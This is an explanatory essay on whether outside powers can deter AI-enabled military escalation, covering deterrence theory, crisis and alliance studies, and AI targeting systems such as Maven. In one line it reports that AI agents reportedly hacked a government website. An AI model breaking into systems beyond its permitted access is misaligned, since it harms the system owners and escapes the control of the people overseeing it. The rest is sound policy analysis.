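# Whether third-party deterrence can restrain an AI-enabled military escalation

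## What third-party deterrence is and where AI enters an escalation

Third-party deterrence is an attempt by a state or alliance outside a dispute to keep the disputants from starting or escalating a war. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Much of the vocabulary dates from the nuclear-armed alliances of the Cold War, but the same questions arise whenever a stronger outsider has a stake in a dispute between others.

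Suppose state A sends armed drones across a disputed border and destroys two of state B's radar stations. The next night, B sends drones to attack the airfield A's drones came from. Neither has yet attacked a city. (India and Pakistan traded drone attacks, among other strikes, in May 2025.) A third state, C, supplies B with arms, trades with A, and wants the exchange to stop before either side uses ballistic missiles.

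C can protect B by threatening to enter the war if A's missiles hit B's cities. It can instead restrain B, its client, by warning that it will stop sending ammunition and satellite images if B strikes A's capital. Or it can mediate, carrying messages between the two capitals and proposing a time for both to cease fire. These roles conflict. If A believes C's threat, B may believe it too and feel free to hit harder. If C criticizes B in public, A may conclude that B stands alone. A state that has armed B for years is also an odd mediator, though it has leverage over B that a neutral state would lack.

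Practitioners usually combine these approaches. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of American commitments abroad, cites the political scientist Timothy Crawford, who argues that the success of such a commitment depends partly on restraining the protected state, as well as on reassuring it, threatening the attacker and accommodating some of what the attacker wants.

### The terms

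C's threat on B's behalf is extended deterrence, which is meant to prevent an attack on another state, while direct deterrence protects the state that makes the threat. How well a threat works depends on its credibility, which is how likely A thinks C is to carry it out. Extended deterrence is harder to make credible because A may doubt that C would suffer losses for B.

The threat can take two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation after an attack, such as air strikes or a trade embargo. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by giving B enough air defences to shoot down most of what A sends. Military deployments tend to suggest one or the other. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* associates the ability to reinforce quickly with denial, and stationing additional strike weapons with punishment.

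General deterrence is ongoing, as when a treaty and years of joint exercises keep A from seriously planning an attack. Immediate deterrence happens in a crisis, when A is already considering a particular strike and C tries to prevent it. Scholars have usually thought general deterrence easier to achieve. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Erica Lonergan suspects that the reverse may be true for new technologies. She notes that great powers have largely failed to deter the development and use of malicious cyber tools in general, but have done better at deterring specific attacks in specific circumstances. Military AI, which draws on the same software and chips as civilian AI, may follow that pattern.

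In the example the shooting has already begun, so C has to do more than deter. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Lonergan draws on, distinguished deterrence, which upholds the status quo, from compellence, which tries to change what someone is already doing. C is trying to deter the missile attack and compel an end to the drone attacks already under way. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, observes that Chinese military scholars tend to merge the two ideas, and that some of them treat a limited use of force as a way to deter. An outsider may therefore see a strike as a failure of deterrence when the government that launched it sees it as a form of deterrence.

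Schelling also held that a threat must include a promise. A must believe that C will hold back if A does; otherwise A gains nothing by complying. AI may undermine this promise more than it undermines the threat.

C also fears entrapment, which is being dragged into an ally's war, while B fears abandonment, which is being left to fight its own war alone. Each step C takes to reassure B, such as an unconditional guarantee, gives B more freedom to take risks that endanger C.

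### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, distinguishes vertical escalation, meaning more violent fighting, from horizontal escalation, meaning fighting that spreads to other places or domains. A would escalate vertically if it followed its drones with missiles, and both vertically and horizontally if it followed them with a cyberattack on B's power grid.

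Escalation is deliberate when leaders choose it. In early 1965 President Lyndon Johnson moved from single reprisal raids on North Vietnam to a sustained bombing campaign, knowing that this enlarged the war.

Escalation is inadvertent when one side deliberately takes an action that it does not consider escalatory but the other side does. In the autumn of 1950, for example, American-led forces in Korea drove north toward the Chinese border. American leaders meant to defeat North Korea and judged that China would stay out. Chinese leaders saw the advance as a threat to China and sent an army across the Yalu River.

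Accidental escalation results from something that nobody intended. Horowitz (2026) retells the best-known case, a near miss, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko gave a false warning of an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. Oko used no machine learning, but Horowitz uses the episode to illustrate what can go wrong when people depend on a computer for information about events they must respond to.

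C needs to know which kind of escalation it faces, because a threat works by influencing decisions. It may change the mind of a government that is planning to escalate. It does little about a misreading, where C would do better to explain each side's intentions to the other. It does nothing about a malfunction, where time and an explanation that the injured side can believe would help.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the last two kinds deserve. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay from the MIT Center for International Studies, accepts that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis but argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, because few wars have begun without policymakers' authorization. This argument concerns how wars start, so it doesn't rule out error within wars that leaders did authorize. The Hague centre's analysts add that the trigger may soon stop mattering, because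 once a crisis is under way, not losing becomes an aim in its own right.

### Where armed forces use AI in late 2026

Lonergan sorts military AI into tools that process intelligence, tools that advise on decisions, software inside weapons, and cyber operations. The first two are hard to separate in practice, and the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 used both on a large scale.

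The main system was Maven, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It proposes targets, identifies the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggests a route and a munition. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's language model, Claude, and the combined system can read damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

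Accounts differ on what the AI contributed. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that American commanders used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not create targets directly but helps flag points of interest for intelligence officers.

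The sharpest dispute is about that school, in the town of Minab, where American missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war. Citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign, Albergotti (2026) reported in March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the site had probably been on a target list for years, and that the people who compiled the list had missed the evidence that part of an old military compound had become a school. Software comparing old and new images might well have caught the change.

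In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon inquiry into the school strike. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's report, officials blamed stale intelligence and cuts in civilian-protection staff, but also said that some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, and as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. An analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

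These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People made the original error. If the officials describe the inquiry correctly, other people then stopped looking for such errors because they assumed the machine would do it.

In Ukraine, the software runs on the weapon itself. Both armies routinely fly drones with what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which a pilot picks the target and the software tracks it for the final seconds after jamming has cut the radio link. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes a small Russian drone whose software selected the target itself on 6 July 2026. Its operators sent it toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and near the station the software chose which object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone struck a wall instead and killed three people.

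The evidence is physical, but most of it comes from one side, Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had no antennas and carried an Nvidia minicomputer of a type that sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so they could read its terrain images and target categories. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

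Whether the weapon was "fully autonomous" depends on which decision one counts. People chose the petrol station and trained the software to look for certain objects, and one Ukrainian drone expert called the weapon a preprogrammed tool. But nobody selected the specific target it attacked, so it meets the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains.

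Cyber operations are harder to observe from outside. Lonergan expects AI to help attackers find weaknesses and write code to exploit them faster and at larger scale, and to help defenders find and repair them. An October essay on British military AI in War on the Rocks (2026) cites Anthropic's threat report, which describes a range of actors using widely available models to improve their cyber attacks. The essay also mentions that the Australian prime minister disclosed in September that OpenAI's agents had reportedly hacked a government website. No state was behind that intrusion, but a government that discovered a similar one during a crisis might need time to be sure of that.

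AI so far has little role in nuclear command. In a June interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work. They noted that China and the United States had agreed publicly in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

### Two readings of AI's effect on stability

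Lonergan contrasts two positions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that a state whose rival is close to superintelligent AI may feel driven to strike before the rival achieves it. Edward Geist thinks AI may help deception at least as much as detection, adding so much uncertainty that no attacker could count on finding and destroying all of an enemy's nuclear forces. Lonergan gives no single verdict, because AI is more like electricity than a weapon, and its effects depend on what it is used for. For an outsider trying to contain a war, the disagreement is about four more specific changes.

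One way AI enters an escalation is by shortening decision time. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that before the attack on Iran, Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours of staff time to minutes. Mediators and alliance councils cannot speed up their telephone calls to match. Lonergan sees speed working both ways. It makes a threatened punishment harder to thwart and so more believable, but if the punishment arrives too fast for anyone to halt it, the implied promise to hold back in return for compliance loses its value. A sceptic can reply that leaders set the pace of a war and could have run a slower campaign with the same tools. Officials said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for checking targets at Minab.

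Autonomous weapons also put fewer people at risk on the side that uses them. Sacks argues that this lowers the political barriers to launching an escalatory operation, especially for governments that place a high value on their soldiers' lives. But a state that has lost only machines has less to avenge, so both sides may find it easier to stop. This second argument applies only while the damage is limited to machines, and the damage in Zaporizhzhia went beyond them.

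Attribution means establishing, to a standard that justifies a response, who carried out an attack. It may become less certain. The Trump administration sought to blame Iranian forces for Minab until weapons analysts identified the fragments as those of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. A hobbyist's computer bought from a reseller does not identify any particular attacker, and malicious code can implicate the wrong party. Drones with last-mile autonomy and drones that select their own targets can look identical from a distance, so C may know whose drone hit a hospital but not whether anyone chose the hospital. But attribution is seldom difficult when two armies are shooting at each other across a border, and Lonergan allows that AI could help governments infer more accurately what an adversary can do and intends to do, provided that the algorithms are reliable and the data sound.

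Finally, leaders may take advice from AI on whether and how to escalate. The simulated battles that commanders reportedly ran with Claude are an early form of this, and researchers have begun to test AI advisers in war games. Horowitz expects the danger to vary over time. People trust a new and fashionable technology more than its performance warrants and stop checking its output, which is roughly what officials described at Minab. Later they can make the opposite error and distrust a system that has become better than they think. He also thinks fear of AI's failures might make governments more careful about where they use it.

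Horowitz, who writes about nuclear weapons, concedes that the evidence on them is too thin for an empirical judgement. He expects much to depend on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government has little reason to hand risky tasks to software in order to react faster unless it doubts that those forces would survive.

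## When an outside power's threat changes an attacker's decision

An outside power's threat prevents an attack when the government planning the attack expects to lose more than it would gain. That government has to estimate what it would gain if outsiders stayed away, what it would lose if one intervened, and how likely intervention is. Political scientists largely accept this description but disagree about what makes intervention seem likely and how often such threats have worked.

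### The attack condition

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, writes the calculation in about its simplest form. Let B be what the attacker gains if nobody responds, C what it loses if the outside power does respond, and R the probability of a response. (B and C are amounts here, not the states of the drone example.) With probability 1 − R the attacker gains B, and with probability R it loses C, so its expected payoff is

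(1 − R)B − RC.

Aambø counts the payoff from not attacking as zero, so the attacker goes ahead if this expression is greater than zero. Moving the terms that contain R to the other side gives B > R(B + C). Dividing by B + C gives the condition:

attack if R < B/(B + C).

The fraction on the right is the deterrence threshold. Aambø uses it to compare voting rules for an alliance, but it applies equally to a single guarantor.

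Suppose a border province is worth 10 to the attacker, which would lose 40 in a war with the guarantor. The guarantee works if the attacker sees at least a 20 percent chance that the guarantor will fight, a threshold given by 10/50. Now suppose new weapons make the conquest faster or cheaper, and the net gain rises to 20. The threshold becomes 20/60, or about 33 percent. An attacker that puts the chance of a response at 25 percent expected 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 before the change and did not attack. After the change it expects 15 − 10 = 5 and attacks, even though the guarantor has done nothing to weaken its promise. To bring the threshold back to 20 percent, the guarantor would have to double the attacker's loss from a war, to 80.

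R is the attacker's estimate, which may be wrong. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the attacker believes the guarantor will fight, regardless of what the guarantor intends.

Aambø describes the set-up as deliberately simple. It assumes that a response wipes out the attacker's gain, which matters for real cases. If the guarantor bombs the attacker's airfields but leaves it holding the province, the expected payoff is B − RC and the threshold is B/C, which is 0.25 for a gain of 10 and 0.50 for a gain of 20. A threat only to punish therefore has to be more believable than a threat to impose the same cost and also reverse the conquest.

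The other assumption is that the attacker loses nothing by staying at peace. If it expects to lose 5 by waiting, because its rival is growing stronger, the first threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.30. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) notes that many German officials before 1914 thought that if war was coming anyway, it was better to fight before Russia grew stronger.

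### Why an outsider's threat starts out weak

A government whose own territory is under attack has an obvious reason to fight, but a guarantor has to choose whether to. If it fights, it loses its own soldiers, money and perhaps cities, while most of what it saves belongs to someone else. It will fight if it values saving the other state more than it fears the war. The attacker knows this but can't see exactly how much the guarantor cares, so it has to estimate the chance that the guarantor will fight, which we call R.

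Nuclear weapons make the mismatch extreme. In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts Thomas Schelling's objection that carrying out the threat would invite Soviet retaliation against American cities, forcing a president to choose between suicide and giving up the ally. An enemy that expected the president to give up the ally would not believe the threat.

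Guarantors also make more promises than they can keep at once. Gasser (2025), in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that the United States built its forces to win a war against one major power, while Russia and China could each start one. An attacker that acts while American forces are busy elsewhere may assign R a low value even if it thinks Washington cares about the victim.

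The doubts are political as well as military. CNAS's *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025) argues that the American nuclear guarantee is losing credibility as the Trump administration openly reconsiders its alliances, and notes that acquiring nuclear weapons has become a legitimate policy option in Japan, South Korea and Ukraine.

### Where credibility comes from

One school of thought holds that a guarantor's threat is believable if everyone can see why it would want to fight, such as when the threatened state is nearby, trades heavily with it, or controls something it needs. The political scientist Vesna Danilovic developed this argument in *When the Stakes Are High* (2002), which traces major powers' credibility mainly to their regional stakes. If Danilovic is right, a government that plainly lacks such an interest can do little in a crisis to make its threat believable.

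Other scholars put more weight on military power, especially forces that can reach the battlefield in time. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, Huth (1988) found that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. Such forces affect more than one part of the attack condition. They reduce the attacker's expected gain even before the guarantor's main army arrives, and they make intervention less daunting for the guarantor and therefore more likely.

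Past behaviour is the most disputed source of credibility. Schelling thought that when a country abandons one ally, its enemies doubt its promises to the others. Daryl Press challenged this in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), a study of how leaders judged each other in the crises of the 1930s and the early Cold War. Press found that leaders mostly considered what the adversary could do now and how much it had at stake, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before.

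Statistical studies give Schelling limited support. Huth found that deterrence failed more often when the defender had previously either backed down or been intransigent against the same attacker. An attacker that has seen the defender back down expects it to do so again, while one that gave way to an intransigent defender may be unwilling to be humiliated again. Signorino and Tarar tested six measures of a defender's record and kept only one in their final analysis. They found that a defender was more likely to fight if its last crisis with the attacker had ended in stalemate. These findings concern a defender's record against the same attacker, so they are much narrower than the idea that every retreat anywhere damages every promise.

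The remaining account concerns signals. Anyone can say they will fight, so an attacker learns little from words alone. A signal is informative if a bluffing government would hesitate to send it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send such a signal. Leaders tie their hands by making it damaging to back down later, for example by making a public pledge that voters will punish them for breaking. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. Leaders sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilize troops. The money is gone whether or not war comes, so spending it gives them no new reason to fight, but a government that didn't care would be unlikely to spend it.

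Schelling saw hand-tying throughout Cold War policy, in alliance treaties, tripwire forces and the deliberate creation of risks that neither side fully controlled. Reiter thinks most of this was an illusion, because leaders fear being locked into the wrong war and so keep a way out. By Reiter's account, every alliance treaty signed since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a member stay out of an ally's war without clearly violating the treaty. American officials mostly did not believe their alliances compelled them to fight. Reiter treats Lyndon Johnson as an exception, because in 1964 he believed a treaty obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam.

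Research on treaty texts supports the same conclusion. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds examined alliances signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that democracies were more likely than other states to promise each other only consultation, or to limit the circumstances in which they must fight. They argue that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking a promise and so take care to make promises they can keep. If so, a loophole lowers R for an attack that falls within it but gives an attacker more reason to believe the treaty's plain promises.

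Most of these accounts are compatible. A guarantor can have a large stake, strong forces nearby and a public pledge, and NATO's larger members have often had all three. The disagreement that matters for policy is whether a guarantor with a weak interest can make its threat credible through signals. Schelling thought it often could. Danilovic and Press give more reason to think that attackers judge the threat by the guarantor's interest rather than its signals.

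### The record of 58 crises

The most heavily used evidence on these questions is a set of 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 that Huth compiled with Bruce Russett. In each crisis, one state threatened another and a third state answered with a threat on the victim's behalf. Huth and Russett recorded whether the first state carried out its threat. In 1961, for example, Iraq threatened newly independent Kuwait, Britain came to Kuwait's defence, and Iraq held back. In 1974, Turkey attacked Cyprus despite Greece's attempt to deter it.

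Deterrence failed in 24 of the 58 cases, or 41.4 percent. Success was associated with the balance of forces at the point of conflict and with the number of troops each side could mobilize within a few months. Longer-term industrial and demographic strength had no reliable effect, and in Huth's original analysis, neither did the defender's possession of nuclear weapons.

Threats also succeeded more often when the defender responded in proportion to the attacker's military preparations, and when its diplomats were firm but flexible rather than bullying or conciliatory. Huth's explanation is that a measured response shows resolve while letting the attacker retreat without losing face. An outsider that wants to stop an escalation therefore has a reason to avoid the most dramatic response.

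Signorino and Tarar reanalysed the same crises with a model in which the attacker anticipates what the defender will do. The model adds room for error to the attack condition. The attacker weights its payoffs from war and from the defender's capitulation by the probability of each, and compares the result with its payoff from leaving things alone. They found that nuclear weapons, alliances, arms transfers and trade did affect outcomes. They also found democracies more willing than other states to fight for the states they had promised to protect, which fits the theory of audience costs. Their model reproduces 93 percent of the outcomes, which is less impressive than it sounds because they estimated 21 coefficients from 58 cases.

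Signorino and Tarar found that the more a threatened state relied on the defender for its arms, the less likely the defender was to fight for it. They suspect that governments often send weapons as a cheap substitute for sending soldiers. The weapons can still help deter an attack by making the recipient harder to beat, but an attacker shouldn't take them as a sign that the supplier will join the war.

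Other scholars read the same history far more pessimistically. Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) reports that Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined Huth and Russett's cases and accepted only ten as true deterrence encounters, with at most two successes. They excluded cases where they found no persuasive evidence that the attacker seriously intended to attack or the defender to defend. Huth and Russett replied that nobody had a consistent rule for inferring intentions from diplomatic documents, and that visible threats and troop movements were a safer guide.

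### Crises that never happened

Fearon thinks both sides of this debate overlooked how their cases arose. A crisis occurs only after general deterrence, the ongoing kind, has failed, as Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) also observe. A list of crises therefore leaves out every government that considered a guarantee and decided not to make a threat.

Besides hiding some successes, this skews the measured success rate, because the governments that start crises differ from those that don't. Take a hypothetical 100 governments that would like to attack a protected state. Eighty are opportunists who will back down if the guarantor shows that it might fight, and 20 will attack anyway. If the guarantee is vague, all 100 make threats. The guarantor responds, the opportunists back down, and the other 20 attack. A historian would count 100 crises and a success rate of 80 percent.

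If the guarantee is firm, the opportunists and ten of the determined governments never make a threat. The other ten determined governments do, and eight of them attack. The historian now counts ten crises and a success rate of 20 percent. By that measure the firm guarantee looks much worse, though it has cut attacks from twenty to eight.

In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), Fearon drew predictions from this reasoning and checked them against the 58 cases. If something shows before a crisis that the defender would probably fight, the defender's threats during the crisis should be more likely to fail. Consistent with this, defenders were somewhat more likely to fight for formal allies, and their threats on behalf of allies were less likely to succeed. Where there were arms transfers, defenders were less likely to fight and their threats were slightly more likely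 to succeed, which also fits the prediction. The correlations are weak, and the results for trade did not match the prediction.

The pattern for military power is stronger. Deterrence succeeded in 18 of the 20 cases in which a minor power made the threat and a major power answered it, but in fewer than half of the others. One explanation is that weak states pick fights over things they hope the major power won't care about, and stop when they learn that it does. This is more likely than the obvious explanation, that the weaker state recognized its weakness and gave up. Fearon finds that hard to believe, because the weaker state must have known who was stronger before it began.

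Nuclear weapons appear to work in a similar way. After 1945, nuclear-armed defenders succeeded in 12 of 15 cases and non-nuclear defenders in 2 of 9. Yet Fearon counts at most two cases in which a nuclear threat could have persuaded the attacker to back down. Attackers mostly challenged nuclear powers over distant and marginal interests. Only one of the 15 nuclear-armed defenders bordered the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others.

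German decisions in two crises show the difference between an opportunist and a determined attacker. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela for unpaid debts, after concluding from inquiries in Washington that the United States was unlikely to object. Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, privately thought it about as likely as not that Russia would fight for Serbia, and backed Austria-Hungary anyway. Russia's mobilization convinced Berlin that Russia meant to fight, but it did not stop the war because German leaders had already accepted that risk.

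Under Fearon's argument, a more believable threat should still be more likely to work in any single crisis. Comparing different crises is misleading because the most believable guarantors face the most determined opponents. The 41.4 percent failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often guarantees fail. It omits the attacks that guarantees prevented before anyone made a threat, which makes deterrence look worse than it is. It may also count as successes some cases in which the challenger never meant to attack, which would make crisis threats look more effective than they are.

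Danilovic tried to correct for some of this in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) by using a new list of crises from 1895 to 1985 and counting compromise as an outcome between success and failure. Danilovic found alliances to be a more reliable predictor than relative power.

### Whether alliances prevent disputes

Researchers can also avoid the selection problem by studying all states over many years, including years without disputes. Brett Ashley Leeds and several co-authors have done this with records of alliances and military disputes since 1816. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds found that a state is less likely to become the target of a dispute when it has allies committed to defend it. Leeds and Jesse Johnson then examined defence pacts from 1816 to 2001. Members of these pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others,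 according to a Rice University release, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). The second finding is relevant to entrapment because it is evidence against the fear that protection generally makes states aggressive.

Deterrence depends on which allies a state has, as well as whether it has any. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes another study, by Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu, of disputes between 1816 and 2000. The study found that potential challengers consider how strong a state's allies are and what foreign-policy positions they hold.

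Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, divided the record into ten-year periods, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and counted its conflicts before and after that year. They concluded that alliances do not prevent war. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) took this finding as a reason to judge alliances by other benefits, such as geostrategic ones. An alliance may even provoke conflict if a rival sees it as a threat.

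Both designs have a weakness. States with allies differ from states without them in wealth, location and much else, and any of these differences might explain why others don't attack them. Comparing a state with its own past removes the differences that stay constant. But governments often sign alliances because they expect trouble, so conflict after the signing may reflect the danger that led to the alliance.

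Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017), replied that their finding survives many of the changes that Kenwick and colleagues made to the research design. James Morrow then reanalysed both teams' data in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017), using a formal model to work out when an alliance should deter and when it should provoke. He found suggestive evidence that alliances deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when the two sides lack that history.

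Morrow's result is the most useful of these for an outside power considering a new guarantee. A promise to defend one of two established rivals adds information about a danger that everybody recognizes, but if the two states are not already rivals, the same promise may persuade the other state that it has acquired an enemy. On balance, the evidence favours Leeds and Johnson for disputes between established rivals, which matter most here, though nobody can run an experiment to settle the question.

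In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether a nuclear power can protect its allies by announcing a commitment or must also station nuclear weapons on their soil. They treat an alliance as a signal that ties the nuclear power's hands and foreign deployment as a sunk-cost signal. According to a summary by PoliSciData, their data for 1950 to 2000 show that alliances with nuclear powers help deter attacks, but stationing the weapons abroad adds no credibility.

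In this comparison, sinking costs is the less effective signal, yet Reiter expects leaders to choose it more readily than tying their hands. They may well prefer it because it leaves them freer. The comparison also has a selection problem. Nuclear powers have reason to station weapons where they think an attack most likely, so a deployment could deter some attacks and still appear to add nothing.

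### Whether the public would support a war for an ally

If a public pledge constrains a leader, it is because citizens want their country to keep it. Researchers can test this more directly with surveys than with crisis records, because in a survey they can vary one feature of an imaginary war and leave the rest unchanged.

Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment that Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf published in 2026. They gave nationally representative samples in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, China, India and Brazil a short account of an invasion of an unnamed country. They randomly varied whether the victim was an ally, whether it was a democracy, whether the respondent's own country had a lot at stake, and whether intervention would be costly. Each respondent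 read one of the 16 versions and used a five-point scale to rate their support for sending troops to stop the invasion.

The alliance swayed British respondents most, followed by Americans, Russians and Chinese, and swayed Indians and Brazilians least. Overall support for defending the victim followed a different order. Russians were especially reluctant under any conditions, while Chinese and Indian respondents were fairly willing even without an alliance. An attacker estimating R needs to know both the level of support and how much a treaty changes it, because a treaty may sway many people in a country where most still oppose the war, and few where most would support it anyway.

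Support is much lower when the proposed response is nuclear. In *Under the Umbrella*, Allison, Herzog and Ko (2022) surveyed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans, showing them realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. The researchers chose this scenario because they considered it one of the most likely to produce demands for nuclear retaliation. Few respondents in any of the three countries supported such retaliation. Support was higher if North Korea had used nuclear weapons first, but still limited. Americans were no more willing to retaliate with nuclear weapons when the attack killed American troops.

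The two surveys suggest that the public supports a promise of conventional help more than a promise of nuclear retaliation, at least in NATO countries. They don't show what a government would do, because opinion can change within hours of a real attack and an American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting the public. The low support among Japanese and South Koreans is still notable, because the nuclear guarantee is supposed to protect them.

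### How AI could change the calculation

AI could change all three terms of the attack condition. It is most likely to raise B, the net gain from a successful attack, for an attacker who strikes first with a prepared plan. Faster targeting makes a quick campaign easier to run, and autonomous weapons reduce the attacker's casualties. A higher B raises the probability of response needed to deter the attack, as in the increase from 0.20 to 0.33. The defender can use the same tools to find and destroy an invading force, which would lower B. Huth's evidence that denying a quick victory helps to deter attacks suggests that a guarantor should supply these tools before a crisis.

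The effect on C depends on who has the better systems. An outside power that can find and strike more targets can inflict greater losses, which lowers the threshold. An attacker that fights mainly with cheap machines, or can shoot down most of what the outside power sends, would lose less.

AI could raise or lower R. Uncrewed weapons may make an outsider more willing to intervene, but an intervention that risks little is also weaker evidence that the outsider would accept a larger war. A fast attack leaves less time to decide on any response, and doubt about who ordered a strike gives a reluctant guarantor a reason to wait. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect that AI may draw great powers further into smaller wars while weakening their ability to calm those wars. If so, R would rise, and a failure of deterrence would be more dangerous for everyone.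 Their judgement is qualitative, and they acknowledge that AI tools for crisis management could limit the effect.

The simple condition also leaves out the chance, F, that a false alarm or mistaken attribution leads the guarantor to punish a state that has not attacked. A state that stays at peace then has an expected loss of FC, and the threshold becomes (B + FC)/(B + C). With B at 10, C at 40 and F at 5 percent, the threshold is 0.24. If hasty reliance on AI raised F to 20 percent, it would be 0.36. An automated system that made retaliation against an attacker more certain could therefore still weaken deterrence if it also made mistaken retaliation more likely.

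## Stationing troops or drones on an ally's soil

A guarantor can make its promise more believable by stationing its own soldiers where the attack would come. A large enough force can help stop the attack. A tripwire force is too small for that, but an attacker would have to kill some of its members, and their deaths would probably bring their home state into the war. In the attack condition, a tripwire raises R, the chance of a response, while a force that can hold ground also lowers B, the attacker's expected gain. Armed drones can help hold ground, but they are probably less effective as a tripwire because destroying them kills no one.

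### The Berlin garrison

Thomas Schelling's main example was West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Up to 12,000 American, British and French soldiers served there during the Cold War, far too few to hold the city against the Soviet army. Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018) quotes Schelling's answer to what such a garrison could do, which was to die "heroically, dramatically, and in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop ...".

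The Soviet Union would have had to kill or capture the American garrison to take West Berlin. An American president would then have faced voters who wanted revenge and foreign governments watching whether the United States would let others kill its soldiers unpunished. Staying out would have been much harder for the president than if all the dead had been Germans. Soviet leaders could foresee this, and Schelling believed it was why they left the city alone.

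A garrison also makes a commitment harder to abandon than a treaty does. France was allied with Czechoslovakia in 1938 but found reasons not to defend it. It would have had more difficulty justifying that decision if several thousand French soldiers had died there. And a tripwire force is cheap compared with an army large enough to win.

### Why a tripwire may fail

Critics of Schelling's argument doubt that deaths compel a government to fight. In 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen on a peacekeeping mission, and ten years later 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu. The United States withdrew from both countries within months, and the public did not object. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 sailors. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

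None of these cases closely resembles Berlin. The troops in Beirut and Mogadishu were not guarding a treaty ally against invasion, and the United States had little at stake in either place. But the cases do show that a president can choose whether to appeal to anger over dead soldiers to build support for a war.

The other objection is that the attacker may win before help arrives, which is known as a fait accompli. In a RAND war game in 2016, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. Once the attacker has overrun the garrison and dug in, the guarantor has to decide whether to retake its ally's territory. That is slower and bloodier than defending it, and democracies are reluctant to start wars that they may not win. The attacker can therefore expect the guarantor to stay out even if the soldiers' deaths anger it.

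### Korea, Belgium and Berlin

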